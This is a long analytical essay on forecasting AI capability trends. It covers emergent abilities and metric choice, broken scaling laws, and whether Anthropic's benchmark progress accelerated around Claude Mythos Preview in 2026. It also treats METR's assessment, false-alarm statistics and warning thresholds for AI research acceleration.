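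Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a task takes ten steps, and that a model gets credit only if all ten succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the chance per step to the tenth power. In this table, the error rate per step falls by half each time, say with every tenfold increase in compute:

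| Success on each step | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all ten | 0.6% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 78% |
| −ln(success on all ten) | 5.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model improves steadily at each step, but its score on the whole task stays near zero and then climbs 49 points over two tenfold increases in compute. The negative logarithm of the success rate, shown in the last row, removes this distortion. It roughly halves with each tenfold increase in compute, so it follows a smooth power law that an analyst can extend. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI used this method to predict the average logarithm of the success rate on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

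Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic with a metric that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, and the sharp jumps became smooth curves. With larger test sets, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the correct option is the model's top choice. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

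The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even with metrics that give partial credit. An all-or-nothing score may also be the right one for some purposes. A program that fails at the last of ten steps may be useless to its user, so a rise from 11% to 60% is a real change in what the model can do. The mistake is to conclude from this rise that the model's underlying progress sped up. An analyst can avoid it by keeping both the all-or-nothing score and a smooth version, and using the smooth one to test for a break.

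### When the scaling curve bends

Scaling laws can have changepoints of their own. Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws together. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error, x is the scale (such as compute), and a is the error that remains at unlimited scale. The break is at x = d. The exponent is c₀ well below the break and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. On a log-log chart, the curve of y − a against x looks like two straight lines joined by a rounded corner.

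The formula fits a wide range of results, including curves that flatten and then fall again. It also shows why small runs may not reveal an upcoming break. If c₁ = 1 and the break is sharp (f = 0.1), a run at half the scale of the break differs from the old power law by about 0.01%, far less than any realistic noise. With the same c₁ and a gradual break (f = 1), the same run differs by 33%, so an analyst could detect the break in advance. A good fit to small runs is therefore evidence against a gradual break nearby, but hardly any evidence against a sharp one.

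Benchmark forecasts add further uncertainty. Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, predicted scores for models trained with ten times more compute than the models used to fit the trend. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on 23 hard tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that task performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes, such as using different text to measure the loss, could completely alter the trend.

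More controlled experiments give better results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. It predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute, which was more accurate than the usual method of predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy. For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training and successfully predicted the rest of a run that took 100,000 GPU-hours. It also found that different training recipes level off at different levels of performance, so a curve fitted to one recipe can't be used to predict another.

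These results suggest that forecasts work best within one family of models, with a fixed training recipe and scores averaged over many tasks. Outsiders comparing models from different labs rarely have any of these advantages, so their forecasts need a much wider predictive distribution. A gap between forecast and result that would alarm the lab may fall within the range outsiders expected.

### On trend in compute, off trend in time

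An analyst who has both a release date and a compute estimate can include both in the baseline:

expected score = a + b·log₁₀(C) + g·t

The coefficient b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and g is the yearly gain from better methods at constant compute. Suppose that b is 10 points and g is 7 points a year. Compute growing 5 times a year rises by 0.7 orders of magnitude, which adds another 7 points, so the frontier normally gains 14 points a year. Two invented models come out six months after the previous record, and both score 13 points above it:

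| Model | Compute relative to last record | Gain expected from time alone | Gain expected from compute and time | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 times | 7 | 13.5 | 13 |
| B | 2.2 times | 7 | 7 | 13 |

Both models are six points above the trend over time and have the same surprisal. When the baseline includes compute, model A is half a point below expectation and only model B is a surprise. Model A's developer used more compute sooner than the trend assumed, and the old relationship between compute and capability accounts for the result. Model B's developer has found something that the relationship didn't include.

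The distinction affects what to expect next. If model A's compute was an exceptional effort, the frontier may not advance until ordinary budgets catch up. On the older estimate, the compute record stood for years after AlphaGo Zero. If budgets have risen permanently, capability will shift to a higher level, but it will rise faster only if compute also grows faster. Other labs may learn model B's method, and they can then apply it to larger runs. But the distinction doesn't help someone who planned around a date, because both models' capabilities arrived equally early.

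Epoch AI found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both major leaps over the previous generation. GPT-4 used an estimated 70 or so times as much training compute as GPT-3, close to what growth of 4 to 5 times a year would give over the time between them. GPT-5 came out two and a half years after GPT-4, and the same growth would have given it roughly 30 to 50 times as much compute. It probably used less than ten times as much, since it used less than GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much as GPT-4. The compute of the final training run can therefore account for most of the first leap but not the second, to which better post-training and longer reasoning probably contributed a great deal.

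DeepSeek-V3 is the opposite of model A. Its ECI score was almost ten points below the record at the time, so it would not appear on a frontier chart. It looks unusual only when we compare its score with its training compute.

This two-part baseline is harder to fit than to use because compute has risen steadily over time, so many combinations of b and g fit the record equally well. If every model had been exactly on the compute trend, an analyst could estimate only the total of 14 points a year, not how much of it came from compute. Models off the compute trend, such as DeepSeek-V3, provide most of the information about the split.

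Errors in the compute estimate also affect the surprise score. With b at 10 points, a confident estimate adds an error with a standard deviation of about 3 points, and a speculative one adds about 9. Model B's six-point excess would be two standard deviations with the confident estimate but only two-thirds of one with the speculative estimate, ignoring errors in the benchmarks or the fitted line. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That is a surprise against time, but outsiders can't tell whether it is also a surprise against compute without a reliable figure for the model's training compute.

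## Was Claude Mythos Preview a single jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic also plotted the model's score on the AECI, its version of the ECI that uses some internal benchmarks. Earlier Anthropic models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview lay well above it. A day later, Anthropic reworded that section of the card so that readers wouldn't confuse AECI scores with public ECI scores.

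### Two slope ratios from the same chart

Anthropic summarised the break with a slope ratio, using the release of a chosen model as the breakpoint. It tried two breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratios differ so much because there was almost no data after either breakpoint. Anthropic had only one new frontier model after Opus 4.6, so the later rate comes from two scores 61 days apart. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, or 17 points a year when annualized over 61 days. Even if the old rate is known exactly, a 90% interval for the ratio would run from 2.5 to 6.1.

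Starting from Opus 4.5 adds a third score and more than doubles the time covered, which cuts the error to just under 8 points a year. But the interval for that ratio runs from 1.0 to 2.7, so it only just rules out no change. Neither interval accounts for the choice of breakpoint.

These estimates also depend on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score 30 days later, the later rate would have been about 45 points a year instead of 67, and the ratio 2.9 instead of 4.3. Anthropic said it didn't know whether future models would stay on the steeper slope.

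Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI, but it kept the details secret. In an informal poll, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted even the fourfold figure, if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.

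### Opus 4.7 lands near the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared both models with a trend line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of trend, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it.

The table gives the chance of a result at least as high if models scatter around the line by 1 or 2 points. The last column assumes that the eight models were evenly spaced over two years, and allows for uncertainty about both the line and the scatter:

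| Model | Scatter | Line and scatter known exactly | Both estimated from eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 1 point | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 600 |
| Mythos Preview | 2 points | 1 in 540 | 1 in 35 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1 point | 16% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 points | 31% | 35% |

Mythos Preview was surprising in every row, but after allowing for wider scatter and uncertainty, it was only about as surprising as five coin flips all landing heads. Opus 4.7 was not especially surprising.

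Opus 4.7's score also helps distinguish between the possible explanations. If Mythos Preview was an outlier, Opus 4.7 should have been on the old trend line. If all of Anthropic's models had shifted to a higher level, it should have been about 5.8 points above that line. If Anthropic's models had followed a steeper straight line since Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, it should have been 6.2 or 6.7 points above, respectively. It was 1.0 point above. With a scatter of 2 points, that result is about 20 times as likely with an expected excess of zero as with an expected excess of six.

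So Opus 4.7 was evidence against a change that affected all of Anthropic's models, whether a level shift or a slope change. It hardly helped distinguish between the two, because their predictions differed by less than a point. A shift confined to one kind of model was still possible. Mythos Preview belonged to a new class above Opus, and whatever made it better might not have reached the Opus line yet. We also couldn't tell from Opus 4.7 whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research, since Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos Preview could help much.

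Opus 4.7 had no effect on Anthropic's slope ratio because the ratio uses only frontier models, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher. This restriction excluded the best evidence available that month against a general speed-up.

### What outsiders could see by the summer

In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in cyber capabilities. That is close to the five months implied by the AECI, so the high score was probably not just an error in Anthropic's index. But both figures describe the same model, and neither measures the rate of progress after it.

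Some of the most striking cyber results also made the jump look larger than it was. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had come very close.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 advanced its capability frontier again. This was a first sign that the company's new level of capability would last.

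Fable 5, a model of the same class, also appeared on Epoch AI's public index, which had never included Mythos Preview. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 14 points a year the frontier would have reached about 161.7 by Fable 5's release. Fable 5 scored 162.5. If the public frontier's pace had doubled in October 2025, the expected score would have been about 171.

A jump at one lab may not show up in the public frontier if that lab was behind. Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 on the public index, when the frontier trend was at about 159.7. On the AECI, Mythos Preview was 4.8 points better than Opus 4.7 after adjusting for the old trend. If a point means about the same on both scales, which is only roughly plausible, that would take Anthropic from four points below the public trend to one point above it. Fable 5's score fits this account well. In June, an outside observer had good evidence that Anthropic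 had caught up but none that the industry had sped up.

In August, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic concluded that AI was making research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was closer to the threshold, at just below two, and that METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this only in November.

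Meanwhile, the slope ratio settled at a lower value than April's 4.28, which was based on two scores, as more scores became available. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a ratio of about 1.7 from the system card for a Haiku model, the smallest in Anthropic's range. The card for Opus 5.5, in late September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

### METR's assessment in November

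METR published the most detailed study of the question on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, though Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes this as about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. April's estimate was almost the same, at 1.86, and also put the break in late 2025, but the new estimate is based on a year of results.

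The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. METR also varied the assumptions behind the index, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the case for a large one depends partly on the index's scale.

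METR's overall judgement also drew on other evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's progress had been comparatively slow before the break, which could inflate the ratio. Tuning models too closely to benchmarks could also inflate it.

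The unreleased models provide most of the evidence for a faster trend. Mowshowitz, who favours that explanation, accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. When the unreleased models are included, the gap above the old trend line keeps growing, which a single jump can't explain.

Those extra data points need care because METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Using internal dates for recent models and release dates for older ones would create a false speed-up. At the old rate, moving a model two months earlier adds 2.3 points to its excess. The data points also may not all be independent. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. dprkay took them to be other versions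 of the same underlying models.

Mythos Preview could also have been both a jump and the start of a faster trend. dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Delaying the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave 1.69. These are rough fits to a chart with large error bars, but if a jump accounts for part of the year's gain, they put the current pace well below double the old one. dprkay's guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

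dprkay's line fitted to recent Opus models alone rises 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. Opus was about five points behind in April, so at those rates it would overtake Mythos in seven to ten months. One of the two slopes therefore has to change. A likely reason for the steep Opus line is that Anthropic can use Mythos models to train smaller ones, in which case part of the rise is Opus catching up to Mythos.

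### Pooled trends and single developers

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. The Anthropic-only analysis may have understated the company's earlier scores, making its later progress look too fast, in which case 1.4 is the better estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Alternatively, other labs may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make 1.9 the better estimate.

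Other developers can affect the estimate because the index fits all models together, so adding theirs can change the distances between Anthropic's own.

Pooling can also hide a real change at a single lab, as two invented labs show. Lab A gains 14 points a year throughout. Lab B gains 8 points in the first year and 16 a year after that:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
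| Lab A | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 | 186 | 200 |
| Lab B | 130 | 138 | 154 | 170 | 186 | 202 |
| Frontier | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 | 186 | 202 |

Lab B doubles its pace after year 1, but the frontier shows no change until year 5, and then it rises only slightly faster. The average of the two labs speeds up by a factor of 1.4, from 11 to 15 points a year. (The match with METR's figure is a coincidence.)

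The opposite error is also possible, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) illustrates it with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

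nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), used the difference between labs to propose another reading of METR's result. On this account the frontier's break in 2024 was really OpenAI's, since its models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models show no such break in 2024. They show one in late 2025, of about the same size, and it is visible in the public ECI without any internal models. Each lab has therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist asks why the Anthropic break can't simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year late.

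The public scores are consistent with this. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic's scores rose 25.9 points, or about 14 a year. Either a steady pace or a rise of 11 points a year until October 2025 and 22 a year afterwards would produce that total. dprkay's jump followed by a faster slope also looks like a milder version of the pattern Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

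The argument has two problems. First, Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's argument works only if the larger gains came from a later increase in scale. Second, the absence of a fourfold speed-up is weak evidence about causes, because Anthropic could have received part of the benefit of reasoning training earlier and AI assistance could have supplied the rest. Benchmark scores would look the same whether one cause doubled the pace or two did so together.

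The highest public score has since risen to 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5 would have reached 167.6 by then, so the model was about five and a half months ahead of the trend. It gained 11.5 points over Fable 5, a rate of about 27 points a year, which is nearly twice the old rate. But the two models' scores come from different versions of the index, and the new rate depends on a single result, as Anthropic's ratio did in April.

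### The dispute over causes

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't rule out a one-off effect from an unusually large model. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's compute trend while Opus 4.7 was below it. That would help explain why the two models, announced nine days apart, differed so much.

METR judged that factors other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

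Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

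In October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that its best internal model made them 12 times faster. That would be enough to double the rate of progress by Cotra's figure, but not by Anthropic's calculation in April, which implied that doubling would take about a 40-fold uplift. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a 12-fold uplift multiplies the rate of progress by 2.1 using Cotra's figure and 1.6 using Anthropic's. The two estimates differ in how much they assume experiments and compute slow research, and no public data show which is right.

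The 12-fold figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR gave it little weight. Staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Evidence from OpenAI weighs against the idea that AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that if it had, OpenAI should be getting a similar benefit, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI's published figures show steep rises in researchers' use of AI and in the code each contributor changes, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. We would expect this pattern if computing capacity limits experiments more than coding does. The evidence isn't decisive, because choosing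 better experiments could speed up progress without increasing their number, and Anthropic may use its models differently.

Outsiders can't check METR's attribution to AI because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, Anthropic made them because the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny says the missing information includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

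The redacted evidence could be stronger than the public case, as Mowshowitz believes, but METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A reader who trusts METR has some reason to give its conclusion more weight, though less than if other analysts could examine the evidence. The benchmark acceleration is better supported than the explanation for it.

### Results that would separate the readings

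The distance above Anthropic's old AECI line is the simplest test of a step against a faster trend. The table extends three readings, using the old rate of 13.6 points a year throughout:

| Reading | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step at Mythos Preview, then the old rate | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| A step, then 1.63 times the old rate | 5.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| 1.9 times the old rate from October 2025 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 18.5 |

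In April the three readings differed by only half a point, so nobody could distinguish them. By October the single-jump reading was more than four points below the other two, and METR's unreleased models are evidence against it. The two faster readings differ by only about two points in October and four in April 2027, so telling them apart will take a few more frontier models.

The public index allows a similar test that doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. A record-setting model released six months after Fable 5.2 should score about 181 on the same version of the index if Fable 5.2 was a single jump, or about 188 if the frontier's pace has doubled.

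Late reasoning gains are harder to distinguish from AI assistance, because both predict a steeper trend at Anthropic. Their predictions differ more for OpenAI, which on nostalgebraist's account has already had its speed-up. If AI assistance is now the main cause, OpenAI's trend should steepen again as its own models become more useful to its researchers. It had not by the end of August, since OpenAI's standard flagship had gained only 2.4 points in four months. The GPT-6 models allow a newer test, provided the comparison uses only OpenAI's models and not the industry frontier.

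The two explanations also imply different future trends at Anthropic. If reasoning training produced a one-time gain, the line should stay straight or the gain should eventually fade. If AI assistance drives progress and keeps improving, the line should steepen again, unless experiments or computing capacity limit progress. A rise in the slope ratio from 1.9 to 2.5 would add about four AECI points in six months, which is twice as large as a scatter of 2 points. But continued hiring could steepen the line too, so an analyst would need to know how many researchers Anthropic had and how much computing capacity they used for experiments.

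## False alarms and the setting of warning thresholds

Anyone who acts on a surprise score needs to know how likely an alarm is to be right. A 1% false-alarm rate means that the method raises an alarm after 1% of the results that arrive while nothing has changed. The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how often trends really change, so it is not necessarily 99%.

Suppose an analyst scores 50 results a year, from several labs and indices, and a real change happens once every two years. If the method has a 1% false-alarm rate and detects 80% of real changes, it produces 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 false alarms a year and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 true ones, so only about 44% of alarms are real.

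A stricter threshold makes each alarm more believable but misses more changes. If scores follow a bell curve, catching 80% of changes at a 1% false-alarm rate means that a real change lifts the score by about 3.2 standard deviations. The same change gives these results at other thresholds:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
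| 5% | 2.5 | 0.47 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 84% |

These shares are averages over weak and strong alarms. In the same example, a score that barely passes the 1% threshold has about a 10% chance of reflecting a real change, while a score of four standard deviations has about a 96% chance. An analyst who reports only that a result "triggered the alarm" leaves out this difference.

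### How often trends break

The least certain number in this calculation is the rate of real changes, one every two years. The research group AI Impacts looked for base rates in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers nearly 40 trends, including the size of ships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the energy released per kilogram of explosive. AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress. It counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least a hundred years as large.

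It found solid evidence that ten events caused large jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one large, well-supported jump. Trends averaged 0.001 of these jumps a year, and the jumps made up an average of 1.4% of a trend's new data points.

Those last two figures lead to very different results for the analyst with 50 results a year. If 1.4% of results are real breaks, about 53% of alarms are real. If there are 0.001 breaks a year, about 1 in 600 is. The two figures differ so much because many of the historical trends ran for centuries with few data points, while AI indices get new results every week or so.

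AI Impacts also searched for jumps and chose many trends because someone thought they contained one, so it treats its rates as upper bounds at best. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

The biggest problem for our purposes is that the study counts only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. On the reasoning-model frontier, that would be 140 ECI points. By the old trends, o1-mini was 39 months ahead and Mythos Preview about five months ahead, so neither would have counted. The study is good evidence that such large jumps are rare but do happen. It provides little evidence about how often a trend doubles its pace, which is the change most people watching AI worry about.

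The ECI's own history is more relevant but very short. It contains one break in 18 frontier results, and at that rate about 82% of the alarms from the same method would be real. The 90% interval for the break rate runs from one every four results to one every 350, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 95% to 19% across that interval. A warning should include a range like this.

### Twenty series at once

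If an analyst tests 20 independent series at the 1% level in each round of results, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given round is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Over ten rounds, the chance is 87%. An analyst who tracks enough series will see a false alarm in nearly every round.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of series. Testing each series at 0.05% keeps the total near 1% a round, but in the running example it cuts detection from 80% to about 45%. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The analyst sorts the tail probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with k/20 of the chosen share. With a share of 10%, the first four limits are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%. If the four smallest probabilities are 0.2%, 0.9%,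 1.4% and 6%, the method flags the first three, while a Bonferroni correction at 10% flags only the first.

AI series are far from independent, because they share benchmarks, developers and often the same models. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which stays at 0.2 a round, but it makes them cluster. If every pair of series has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 18% to about 10%, while the chance of two or more rises from 1.7% to about 4%. Jumps in three coding benchmarks in the same week are therefore weaker evidence than three independent jumps, because one leaked set of test questions, or one lab's decision to use more computation per answer, could have caused them all.

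### What each mistake costs

No false-alarm rate is right for every purpose. Let p be the probability that a change is real, given the alarm and the base rate. C is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L is the cost of missing a real change. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

act when p > C / (C + L)

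The warning threshold depends only on how bad a missed change is relative to a false alarm. If missing a change is nine times as bad, a 10% probability that the trend has changed is enough to justify a warning.

L should include only the loss that the response would prevent. An extra evaluation prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, so its L is smaller than the full damage from an unnoticed acceleration. But its C is usually smaller still. The table sets L at 100 for every response, with the same base rate and size of change as before:

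| Response | C | Act when p exceeds | Score needed | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run another evaluation | 5 | 5% | 2.1 SD | 0.9 |
| Delay a release by a month | 50 | 33% | 2.8 SD | 0.12 |
| Halt training | 100 | 50% | 3.0 SD | 0.06 |

The costs are invented, and people will disagree about them, especially about L, which is a good reason to write them down. Two people who agree that there is a 20% chance of a real acceleration can still disagree about halting training because they put different values on the delay, and more benchmark results will not settle that disagreement.

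When C is small enough relative to L, a response is worth making without waiting for an alarm. For example, if one result in a hundred reflects a real change, an evaluation whose C is less than about a hundredth of L is worth running on every new model.

False alarms also make people slower to respond next time, an effect that is easy to leave out of C. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted over 2.5 million, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the more than 12,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms that they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when more alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. The study was observational,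 so busy shifts could explain part of the delay.

Alarm fatigue can be reduced without a better sensor. Whalen and colleagues (2014) describe how staff on a cardiac unit in Boston changed the default settings so that minor alarms no longer sounded and important ones required a response. Audible alarms fell by 89%. An AI analyst who gets one alarm a year won't be worn down as hospital staff are, but a government that has twice cleared its schedule for false alarms about accelerating AI progress may well ignore a third.

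### A warning in two stages

A cheap check between the alarm and the expensive response gets around much of this trade-off. Using the same invented costs, a two-stage warning could work like this:

1. A score above 2.1 standard deviations triggers a new evaluation. This happens about 1.3 times a year, with 0.9 false alarms and 0.43 true ones, so about a third of alarms are real.
2. The evaluation uses fresh tasks that the developer has never seen. Suppose it confirms 90% of real changes and 5% of false alarms. That leaves 0.39 true and 0.045 false confirmations a year, so about 90% are real.

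A confirmed alarm is well above the 50% threshold for halting training. The system catches 77% of real changes, whereas a single test strict enough to justify a halt by itself would catch only 55%, with slightly more false alarms. The system requires 1.3 extra evaluations a year and delays the decision to halt by however many weeks they take. During that time, the developer could postpone steps that are hard to reverse.

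The gain depends on the second test having different errors from the first. If the evaluation reused the same benchmarks and half of the false alarms recurred, only 46% of confirmed alarms would be real, which is too few to justify a halt. An alarm that fails the second test still has about a 5% chance of being real, so the analyst should keep monitoring the series.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

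Few developers have published a threshold based on the rate of progress itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one in its current version, which took effect on 8 July. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 wording, under which a model would cross the threshold if it could cause "dramatic acceleration". This meant making two years of progress in one, compared with the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computation. It estimated past growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was two years' growth at that rate, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a single year.

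The policy has since changed. In April 2026, the company clarified that it meant a doubling of overall progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

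The warning threshold depends heavily on the baseline. On Epoch AI's public index, the frontier rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. Doubling the earlier pace would take about 17 points a year, while doubling the later one would take 31. There is a good case for the higher threshold, because the 2024 speed-up probably owed little to AI doing research.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's August description of the doubling as "a potential early warning". The danger Anthropic has in mind is self-reinforcing progress that multiplies effective compute by between 1,000 and 10 billion within a year. If the 2024 figures still hold, a doubling would reach the bottom of that range, which leaves little margin between the warning and the danger.

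Statements about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold changed quickly in the autumn:

| Date (2026) | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic, securities filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Models from July had plausibly crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic, system card | Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though this is uncertain |
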